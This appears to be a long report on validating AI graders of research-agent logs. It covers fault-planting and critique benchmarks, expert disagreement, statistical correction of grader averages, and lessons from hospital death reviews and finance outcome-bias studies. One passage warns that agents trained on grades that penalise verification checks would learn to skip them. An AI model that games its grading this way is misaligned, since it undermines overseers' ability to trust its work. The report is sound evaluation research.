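The judge's largest gain over the single reading is in the share of failures found. Fei and colleagues attribute this to file access, which makes sense for faults such as a report describing a method the code never ran. But the judge also had the detailed rubric, and the single reading was done without either. A fair test of file access would use the same rubric for both.

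The experts had also refined the failure patterns on these same 50 runs, so the runs were not a fresh test. If the table's first three percentages pool all patterns and runs, they imply that the experts marked about 11 patterns per run and the judge about 10, yet the judge averaged 16 across all 800 runs. The reason for this gap is unclear. The sample covered all eight systems, so it shouldn't have far fewer failures per run than the rest. The judge may have been stricter outside the sample, or the team may have counted failures differently in the test. In either case, the agreement between the judge and the experts (κ = 0.75) may not hold for the other 750 runs.

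Fei and colleagues publish only the overall numbers, which don't show how often the judge agrees with experts on failures of research judgment, such as sticking to one hypothesis or stopping too early. The judge could score 0.75 by being very good at comparing reports with code and poor at everything else.

It also had access to withheld answers where they existed. These help it catch false claims, but hindsight can bias how it judges the agent's choices.

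### Finding planted faults

With unaltered runs, nobody knows how many faults the experts missed. *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) avoids this problem by planting faults in records of AI agents doing research on the web. A language model introduced one fault into each record, either in a single step of the log or in a passage of the final report, and two people checked the edits. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered records. Fourteen models then scored the two versions separately, and a model succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

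The best results were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in the use of tools and 47.5% for faults in the report. A tie counts as a failure, so these scores are not equivalent to picking a version at random. A model that gives both versions 4 out of 5 has missed the fault, but it hasn't preferred the bad version. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs. Random guessing would almost never produce that result, so the model presumably gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

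Models did much better when they judged single steps instead of the whole record. On process faults, with a rubric, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of this gain comes from giving the model the step that contains the fault. In a real log, the grader would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm on any of them. Whole-record judging was better for a few faults that depend on context, such as shallow reflection, which is closer to the failures that matter in research judgment.

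The planted faults were deliberately small, and the agents searched the web rather than running experiments. A model that misses a subtly weakened step might still detect that an agent spent 60 hours on the wrong comparison. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on a model to score a whole log.

### Checking the critiques

In *Counsel* (June 2026), language models criticised, step by step, 225 runs by agents doing customer service or data analysis. Experienced data scientists then checked each of the 1,131 criticisms, deciding whether the step really contained an error and, if so, whether the model had explained it correctly.

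| Judge | Criticisms | Right step | Right step and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

These percentages come from pooling the published counts. The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% and 65%. By either calculation, in about a quarter of their criticisms the better judges found a real error but gave a wrong or inadequate reason for it. A team that tests only whether its AI grader flags the right decisions wouldn't notice this, and a developer who relied on those explanations to fix the agent would often fix the wrong thing.

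The checkers looked only at steps that a model had flagged, so the study can't show how many errors every judge missed. A judge can also look good by making few criticisms. Criticisms from Qwen3 and the high-effort GPT-OSS were about equally reliable, but GPT-OSS made 250 fully correct ones and Qwen3 made 148.

Hindsight may have affected the checking too. The models graded each step without access to later steps, but the data scientists could see the whole run. An objection that was reasonable at the time may have looked wrong to a data scientist who knew the agent corrected itself two steps later.

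### Predicting researchers' preferences

People agree much more easily on errors in code and customer service than on the value of a research idea. TASTE tests how well models judge research ideas, using pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong preference after discussion. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Fable 5 came first, matching the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while other researchers would match them an estimated 77% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

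Most of this ranking could be luck. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points. The 19 scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is what 19 guessers would produce. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average.

Some other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs left after removing the four most common proposals. But small changes in the question can affect agreement as much as the choice of model. When Baig and colleagues asked Opus 5 for its own preference instead of asking it to predict a particular researcher's, its agreement with the researchers rose from 51% to 62%.

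Baig and colleagues also found two biases, the first of which is sensitivity to presentation order. Swapping the two proposals changed the most sensitive model's stated probability by an average of 25 points. For Fable 5 the change was only 4 points, no more than when it answered the same question twice. They averaged over both orders, which removes the direct effect, but models that were sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

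The second bias is giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt. The researchers' rubric, which the models were also given, said not to focus on this. When both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on fit with that prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A grader of research logs could easily make the same mistake by rewarding an agent for following its brief when a good researcher would have questioned it.

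In TASTE, adding examples of the experts' grades to a model's instructions, to teach it their standards, helped some models and not others. It might fail because a model can use the examples to guess how a researcher will grade, which may predict the next grade without judging the research. According to its explanation, one model chose between two proposals on the basis that a researcher "clusters at 3" and disliked projects built on synthetic data.

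No TASTE scores seem to have appeared by early December 2026 for models released since August, and the judges in REFLECT and Counsel are older still. Opus 5.5's success at choosing experiments in TasteVal is a reason to expect improvement, but TasteVal doesn't test grading, because the model gets a score after each experiment and can correct itself.

### Why a named fault is easier to validate

REFLECT deliberately adds faults to a log, so there is no doubt which version is worse. Naturally occurring faults can also be easy to confirm if they are clearly defined. For example, anyone can check whether a paper misreports its accuracy by comparing it with the result file.

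A poor research direction is harder to plant and to confirm. Trying the alternative a reviewer prefers could take days, and a single failure wouldn't show that it had been a poor choice. The team usually has to rely on expert opinion, so its test of the grader is limited by how well its experts agree.

A team can test part of this by changing the evidence in a log while keeping the agent's conclusion the same. For the invented run, a second version of the log could report the 0.2-point gap as the average of 20 pairs of models instead of one pair, with a margin of about one point either way. A competent grader should rate the conclusion much higher in the second version. This tests whether the grader can assess evidence, but not whether it can recognise a promising hypothesis.

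### Correcting the average with a few expert grades

An AI grader that is consistently too generous can still be useful if the aim is to estimate an agent's average grade. The experts grade a random sample of runs, and the team uses the average gap between their grades and the AI's to correct the AI's average on all the others. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = AI average on the other runs + (expert average − AI average on the sample)

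Suppose the AI gives 500 runs an average grade of 3.4. On another 50 runs, which both graded, the experts average 2.8 and the AI averages 3.3. The corrected average for the 500 runs is 3.4 + (2.8 − 3.3) = 2.9.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the AI follows the experts from run to run. If the AI's grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the gaps between AI and expert grades have one of 0.6, the standard error is

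√(0.8² / 500 + 0.6² / 50) ≈ 0.09.

If the experts' grades have a standard deviation of 1, their 50 grades alone would give a standard error of 0.14. They would have to grade about 118 runs to match the corrected estimate's precision. At $300 in reviewers' pay per short run, avoiding those 68 additional reviews saves about $20,000, minus the cost of the AI grader.

A poor AI grader can make the estimate less precise. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error rises to 0.17, and the team would do better to ignore the AI's grades. Weighted versions of the method avoid most of this loss of precision by relying less on the AI's grades when they follow the experts' poorly.

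The runs that experts grade have to be a random sample. If the experts pick the runs that look interesting, the correction will be right only for interesting runs. A team that compares two agents also needs a separate sample for each, because the AI grader may overrate one of them more than the other. The correction applies only to averages, so the AI's grade for any single run is as unreliable as before.

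### When experts barely agree

Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' average grade as the truth. This is reasonable when they grade whether results were misreported, but much less so when they grade the choice of research direction, where experts often disagree.

Suppose one proposal in each of 100 pairs is better, and an expert picks it in 60 of them. A perfect grader would agree with this expert on exactly those 60 pairs. A second grader that is also right on only 60 pairs, and shares 20 of the expert's 40 mistakes, would agree with the expert on 60 pairs too: 40 where both are right and 20 where both are wrong. The agreement rate therefore can't be used to distinguish the perfect grader from one with some of the expert's prejudices. Tuning a grader for more agreement could even favour the second, because a grader can agree with this expert on more than 60 pairs only by sharing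 some of the expert's mistakes.

Two such experts with independent errors would agree on 52% of pairs, close to the 53% that Baig and colleagues found before they filtered their data. Agreement is more informative on the filtered pairs. If two researchers agree 77% of the time and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% agreement with the researchers implies that it was right about 64% of the time. It would then be a worse judge than the researchers, unless the researchers share a mistaken view that the model doesn't hold.

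An AI grader may be right when it disagrees with experts. Wen and colleagues trained a model that beat most of their experts at picking the better of two published methods, so a test of agreement with those experts would have counted some of its correct answers as errors. Published results showed which method was better. For an agent's choice of direction, a team could get similar evidence on a small scale by picking decisions on which the AI grader and the experts disagree, and running both options where the experiments need little compute.

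## What medicine and finance learned from reviewing past decisions

Reviewing a death in hospital is much like reviewing an agent's run. Doctors read a long record of a colleague's decisions, usually knowing how the case ended, and they often disagree with each other about which decisions were sound. Medical researchers have studied this task for decades, and finance researchers have studied a simpler version. None of the studies below involved research agents, so they are better evidence of which problems to expect than of how large those problems will be.

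### How hospitals review a case

*Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reporting research on medical error, describes reading records after the fact as still the gold standard in the field. There are two basic methods. In an explicit review, reviewers check the record against fixed criteria, such as whether a patient with sepsis received antibiotics. In an implicit review, an experienced doctor reads the record and judges the care by their own standards. For the invented run on document order, a reviewer using the explicit method would check whether the agent trained more than one pair of models before drawing a conclusion. A reviewer using the implicit method would judge whether it was reasonable to drop the hypothesis at hour 10.

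Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013) write in *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* that fixed criteria suit large audits, while clinical judgement is probably better at capturing detail. But doctors who review without structure often disagree. The team's compromise, now known as structured judgement review, lets the reviewer judge freely but requires a score and a short written reason for each phase of care, and then for the care as a whole. The National Mortality Case Record Review Programme's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016) is a guide for doctors who review deaths this way in English and Scottish hospitals.

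Most deaths don't get a full review. At the five hospital organisations in *Understanding the factors influencing implementation of a new national patient safety policy*, a senior clinician generally screened the records of every death and passed on those that were unexpected or raised concerns about care. Another senior clinician, who usually hadn't treated the patient, then did the full review. On Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's form, a case needs no further action if the overall score is at least 3 out of 5 and the reviewer found no problem that led or probably led to harm.

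Organisers of a log review could follow the same steps. They would use a quick screening to pick runs for full review, then have someone who didn't build or operate the agent fill in the form. For the invented run, the completed form might look like this.

| Phase in a hospital | Phase in the invented run | Score (1–5) | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Planning, hours 0–6 | 3 | Bold hypothesis, but the budget allowed for it. One small pair was acceptable as a check that the code worked. |
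| Initial management | First results, hours 6–10 | 1 | Dropped the hypothesis over a gap well inside the noise. Four more pairs would have cost 8% of the processor budget. |
| Later management | Other sorting methods and the paper, hours 10–96 | 2 | Never returned to the question. Answered a fair objection with caveats and stopped with 130 processor-hours left. |
| Overall | | 1 | The main conclusion has almost no support, and the agent could easily have tested it. |

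The phase scores average 2, but the overall score is 1. Hutchinson and colleagues warn against averaging phase scores and give the example of a patient whose care was excellent until moments before death.

### What the written reasons add

To test the method, 40 physicians reviewed 1,566 records from 20 English hospitals, one physician per record. Hutchinson and colleagues then analysed the comments on the 119 patients who had died. In 83% of the comments, the reviewer stated a judgement explicitly, such as "pitiful dose" of a drug. In the rest, the reviewer only implied one, for example by noting that a test was missing. A log reviewer who writes "no second seed" could likewise be criticising the run or just describing it. Other reviewers can check and dispute a comment more easily if it states the judgement and the reason for it, as in "should have trained more pairs, because one can't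 detect a two-point gain".

The physicians scored 21 of the deaths below satisfactory, and in 15 of these they wrote a comment that justified the score. Poor management was the concern in 12 cases, but only one of those involved a single main event, and usually several smaller faults had added up. An agent's run could fail in the same way, and capping the overall score just above the score of the worst critical decision wouldn't catch it.

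The wording of the scale could also have let the outcome influence the grades. The lowest score was for care that fell short and harmed or could have harmed the patient, while the next two were for lapses that could not have caused harm. A reviewer who knows that the patient died will find it hard to say that a lapse couldn't have caused harm. A scale for log reviews should therefore not mention harm to the project.

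A few fixed criteria can make an expert's judgement stricter. At one English hospital group, the doctors who reviewed the care of dying patients often had no training in palliative medicine, and reviewers rated 96% of this care good or excellent. After the group gave them written indicators of good care, they rated 68% that highly, similar to their ratings for other phases of care. The two sets of reviews covered different patients, so the indicators may not explain the whole drop. Still, a machine learning expert would probably benefit from similar written criteria when judging an agent's use of statistics or its work in biology.

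### The same care with a different ending

The best experiment on how outcomes affect medical reviewers used the random swap described earlier for agent logs. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had a temporary or permanent injury from anaesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that differed only in how severe the injury was, then divided the versions at random into two sets. The reviewers were 112 practising anaesthetists who didn't know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

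When a temporary injury became permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When a permanent injury became temporary, that share rose by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

These reviewers were specialists judging work in their own field, so expertise alone doesn't prevent the bias. But they relied on their personal sense of reasonable practice, so the study can't show whether fixed criteria or written reasons would have helped. It also compared bad outcomes with worse ones, and the difference in reviewers' judgments could be larger between a success and a failure.

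PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, advises hiding the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes. This is impossible in a review of deaths, because the death is the reason for the review. Organisers of a log review create the same problem if they send reviewers only failed runs.

*A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) used structured judgement review on survivors as well as on patients who died. It examined the records of 390 people who became seriously ill on a hospital ward; 340 avoided intensive care and survived, and 50 went to intensive care and died. The median care score was 3 out of 5 for the survivors and 4 for those who died. By the study's counts, care was at least adequate for 85% of survivors and 92% of those who died, although the text gives the second figure as 96%. Within four hours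 of the first alarm, doctors had reassessed 90% of the patients who died, compared with 48% of the survivors.

This result is weak evidence against outcome bias, even though it runs in the opposite direction. The patients who died were sicker, and staff seem to have recognised this and responded faster. Knowing about the deaths may still have lowered the scores, and only a swap of outcomes like Caplan's could show by how much. The study is more useful as an example of better care coinciding with worse results, a pattern that a review of deaths alone would have missed.

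The two reviewers agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 and a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.89. However, like AutoResearchEval's experts, they belonged to one research team and discussed cases with each other.

### Finding a fault and calling it preventable

Doctors agree more about whether a record contains a certain kind of fault than about whether that fault changed the outcome. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers applied fixed categories of error to 430 surgical deaths and agreed about decision-making errors with a kappa of 0.85. They had refined the categories on earlier cases and tested them on new ones, a step missing from AutoResearchEval. In *Trauma-related preventable death*, five specialists from different fields classified 36 deaths as preventable, potentially preventable or not preventable, with a kappa of only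 0.30. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports the same contrast in the Netherlands.

A doctor who calls a death preventable has to guess what would have happened with different care. Log reviewers have to make the same kind of guess if they are asked whether a better decision would have saved the project. Asking whether the decision was reasonable avoids that guess, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers were less consistent about how well clinicians had managed a case than about its outcome, and none of the measures of management had a reliability above 0.40. Individual reviewers had systematically different standards, and so did physicians and nurse practitioners as groups. Reviewers also had trouble distinguishing between the cases.

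In the best-known study of preventable deaths, by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, 14 internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals (*Errors in the report on medical errors?*, 2001). According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewers thought better care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. The reviewers didn't all agree.

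An investigator from an earlier study replied in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001). The investigator argued that the figure of 6% was close to the earlier study's 8%, even though many doctors by then wanted to show that errors were rarer than people said. But similar averages don't show that reviewers agree about individual cases, because two reviewers can each call 6% of deaths preventable and pick almost entirely different ones.

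Unreliable reviews can also make a rare fault look common, a problem that Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) demonstrated with simulations. The Royal College of Physicians' *Project information* puts the share of hospital deaths that are potentially preventable at around 3–5%. Suppose the true figure is 3%, and a reviewer recognises 80% of these deaths but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reviewer then flags

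0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 7.3%

of all deaths. This is more than twice the true rate, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong. A single reviewer who counts invented results in agents' logs could overstate how common they are in the same way.

### How many reviews a verdict needs

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) collected 23 studies of preventable deaths and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for a single review. They calculate that at a kappa of 0.35, a high-stakes decision about one case needs 8 to 17 reviews. The Spearman–Brown formula also gives 8 reviews for a reliability of 0.8 and 17 for 0.9.

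Telling one hospital from another could take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital, though this estimate comes from only one study. At the earlier estimate of $150 in reviewer pay for a short agent run, the same number of reviews would cost $30,000 to $45,000 per agent. Agents may differ from one another more than hospitals do, in which case fewer reviews would be enough.

Published reliability figures need checking before anyone plans a review around them. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* gives a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts only 0.39 for the average of four such reviewers, so the two figures can't both be right unless they measure different things. The low figure for a single reviewer is easier to explain, because 80% of the ratings were exactly 0 on a scale from 0 to 100,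 which left little variation for reviewers to agree about.

High agreement on a few cases is also weak evidence. In *What's in a Number*, 11 trained reviewers reached 96% agreement on whether staff had been right to transfer nursing home residents, but they had only five records in common. If nearly every transfer was appropriate, even careless reviewers would have agreed.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* reports a large review of deaths in English hospitals. The organisers recruited 67 experienced doctors, trained them for a day and sent them to hospitals they had no connection with. The doctors discussed every death they thought might have been avoidable with an expert reviewer. This second look reduces the number of deaths wrongly judged avoidable, but it can't catch avoidable deaths that the first doctor judged unavoidable. In a log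 review, the second reader should therefore also check some decisions that the first reader called sound.

### Discussion between reviewers

A study published in 2000 tested whether discussion makes physicians' grades of hospital records more reliable. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of 95 records. Each patient had suffered a severe complication linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as a very low potassium level. The physicians graded the records alone, discussed their differences in pairs and then graded the records again. The table shows the reliability of the grades between partners and between physicians from different pairs.

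| | Partners, before | Partners, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether medical care caused the problem | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After partners discussed a record, they agreed with each other much more, but hardly any more with physicians who had taken part in other discussions. Partners also agreed more than physicians who weren't partners even before discussing a record, presumably because they had learned each other's standards on earlier cases. TASTE's comparison across pairs can detect this kind of conformity.

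The figures can also be used to compare discussion with simply keeping two reviewers apart. If they are correlations between single grades, the average of two partners' quality grades after discussion has a reliability of

0.17 / ((1 + 0.58) / 2) ≈ 0.22.

For two physicians from different pairs who never talk, it is

0.14 / ((1 + 0.14) / 2) ≈ 0.25.

The difference may be due to chance, but the discussion took extra time and gained almost nothing.

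Larger meetings don't necessarily settle disagreements either. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 49 surgeons and trainees reviewed each of 22 cases. On average, only half of them found a quality problem in a given case, even after group discussion. Trainees were more likely than senior surgeons to report a problem, while senior surgeons were more likely to call the care controversial or inappropriate. Recruiting only senior researchers or only students to review logs may therefore lead to different verdicts than recruiting both.

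### Reviews of loans, projects and trades

Banks keep a file on each loan, with the borrower's accounts, the analysis behind the loan and the approval. In a credit file review, staff who had no part in the approval read a sample of these files to check whether the accounts supported the analysis and whether the terms followed the bank's policy. The sample includes loans that borrowers are still repaying, so reviewers can find a badly made loan before the borrower stops paying. Reviewers of agents should also read successful runs as well as failed ones. The comparison is imperfect because credit reviewers can usually see the payments so far, and they spend much of their time assessing the loan's present risk rather than the original decision.

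In a post-completion audit, a company compares the actual costs and sales of a finished investment, such as a new factory, with those forecast in the proposal. The forecasts are valuable because staff wrote them before anyone knew the result. But a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. Suppose proposals return 10% on average, and half of the variation in forecasts is error. Projects with a forecast return of 20% will return 15% on average, even if the forecasters are unbiased. Companies approve the proposals with the highest forecasts, so they should expect approved projects to return less than forecast on average.

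The same applies to an agent that tries ten ideas in small tests and takes the best one forward. The gain will probably shrink in the main experiment. A reviewer shouldn't fault the agent for that, but can fault it for planning as if the small test's result were exact. Post-completion audits also leave out the projects a company turned down, so they can't show whether it rejected good ones. An agent's log at least lists some of the ideas it dropped.

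Writing down the reasons for a trade beforehand is established practice in some settings and only recommended in others. Under European Union rules, investment advisers must give retail clients a written statement of how a recommendation suits them, normally before the trade. Investment committees often base their decisions on a written proposal that stays on file. Popular books go further and recommend a decision journal, in which investors record their reasons, the odds they expect and what would change their minds. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. People may also write down reasons to protect themselves rather than to explain the decision.

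An agent's log contains many reasons written at the time, but it often lacks the odds or a condition for changing course. Organisers could instruct the agent to write both before each experiment. At hour 6 of the invented run, the agent might have written that it would drop the hypothesis if the gap was below two points. A reviewer would have seen immediately that one pair of models can't measure a gap that small. But the instruction might also improve the agent's choices, in which case the review would no longer show how the agent behaves without it.

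### Outcome bias in judging investors and auditors

Outcome bias is convenient to test in finance because experimenters can state the exact odds. In a Dutch laboratory, 67 pairs of students each played a game with one as investor and the other as manager. The manager divided 100 of the investor's points between a safe asset and a gamble. The gamble had a one-in-three chance of a 250% profit and otherwise lost the whole stake. The investor saw the split and could reward the manager with up to 100 points from a separate fund. Each pair played five rounds, so investors had a reason to reward decisions they wanted the manager to repeat.

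Investors who chose the manager's reward after learning the result of the gamble gave an average of 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Those who chose it before learning the result gave about 19 points either way. The manager had no influence on the gamble, so the investors who knew the result were largely rewarding luck.

A follow-up with 297 people online tried asking about the decision and the outcome in separate questions, but participants still rated the same decision higher after a win than after a loss. A separate box for the outcome on a log reviewer's form is therefore unlikely to stop the outcome from affecting the decision's grade. The follow-up also had a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, which the online repeat of the heart operation case lacked. Compared with that group's ratings, wins raised the grade more than losses lowered it. If log reviewers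 behave the same way, they will overrate lucky agents more than they underrate unlucky ones.

Agreeing on a standard in advance didn't solve the problem either. In a third experiment, 162 investors first told their managers how much risk they wanted. On a scale where 0 is neutral, their average satisfaction with the decision was 0.6 when the manager followed the request and lost, and 1.1 when the manager departed from it and won. Log reviewers may find it easier to set luck aside because, unlike these investors, they don't have their own money at stake.

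In Baron and Hershey's gambles, people also rated the decision-maker's thinking higher when the rejected option turned out badly. Similarly, a log reviewer may mark down an agent's decision to drop a hypothesis just because the reviewer knows that another agent succeeded with it.

An auditor who notices an odd figure may spend hours investigating it and find that it is correct. In experiments, evaluators have rated such auditors lower than others who did the same work and found an error, although both had equally good reason to look. Similarly, when an AI agent repeats a surprising experiment and gets the same result, the repeat can look like wasted budget. If developers train agents on grades that penalise such checks, the agents will probably learn to skip them.

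### Where open research differs

The physicians in Hutchinson's study had national guidelines for their specialty, and the scale referred to current best practice. Machine learning has a few comparable rules that organisers can turn into explicit criteria, such as keeping test data out of training and measuring how much results vary between seeds. But no guideline covers which of three hypotheses to try first, so reviewers have to rely on the kind of judgement experts disagree about most.

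Medical researchers also disagree about whether to count omissions, such as a treatment that nobody gave. Griffey and colleagues explain that some methods leave omissions out, partly because critics think judgments about them are especially prone to hindsight bias. A log review can't leave them out, since the main fault at hour 10 was the agent's failure to repeat a test. Griffey and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether they count a chain of events with one cause as one event or several. Reviewers face the same choice with the invented run's early mistake and missed repairs.

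Banks can learn a lot from results alone because they make many similar loans. If a bank estimates that each of its 1,000 loans has a 2% risk of default, it should expect about 20 defaults. If defaults are independent, the chance of 35 or more is about one in a thousand, so 35 defaults would be good evidence that the bank's lending was riskier than it thought. This evidence is weaker in a recession, when many borrowers default together. A team with ten agent runs on ten different research questions has no comparable statistic, so it has to read the logs.

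AI research agents' logs are more complete than hospital charts. Ede and colleagues note that staff don't document all the care they give, so a missing entry in a chart doesn't prove that nobody acted. If an agent's software records every tool call and the log contains no second training run, the agent didn't do one. But the agent's reasons may be harder to recover than a doctor's, because reviewers can ask a doctor what they were thinking at the time, while a model's later explanation is newly generated text that may not reflect its original reasons.

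Organisers can also repeat part of a run, whereas doctors have to guess whether different care would have saved a patient. Suppose the organisers restart the agent 20 times from hour 10. In ten restarts it drops the hypothesis as before, and in the other ten they instruct it to train four more pairs of models. If two of the first ten and eight of the second ten end with a conclusion that their data support, the decision very probably mattered, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. At $3,000 a run, this could cost up to $60,000, so it is worth doing only for kinds of decision that agents face often. The restarts would measure how much the decision harmed the project, but whether it was reasonable still depends on whether the agent could have recognised the better option at hour 10.
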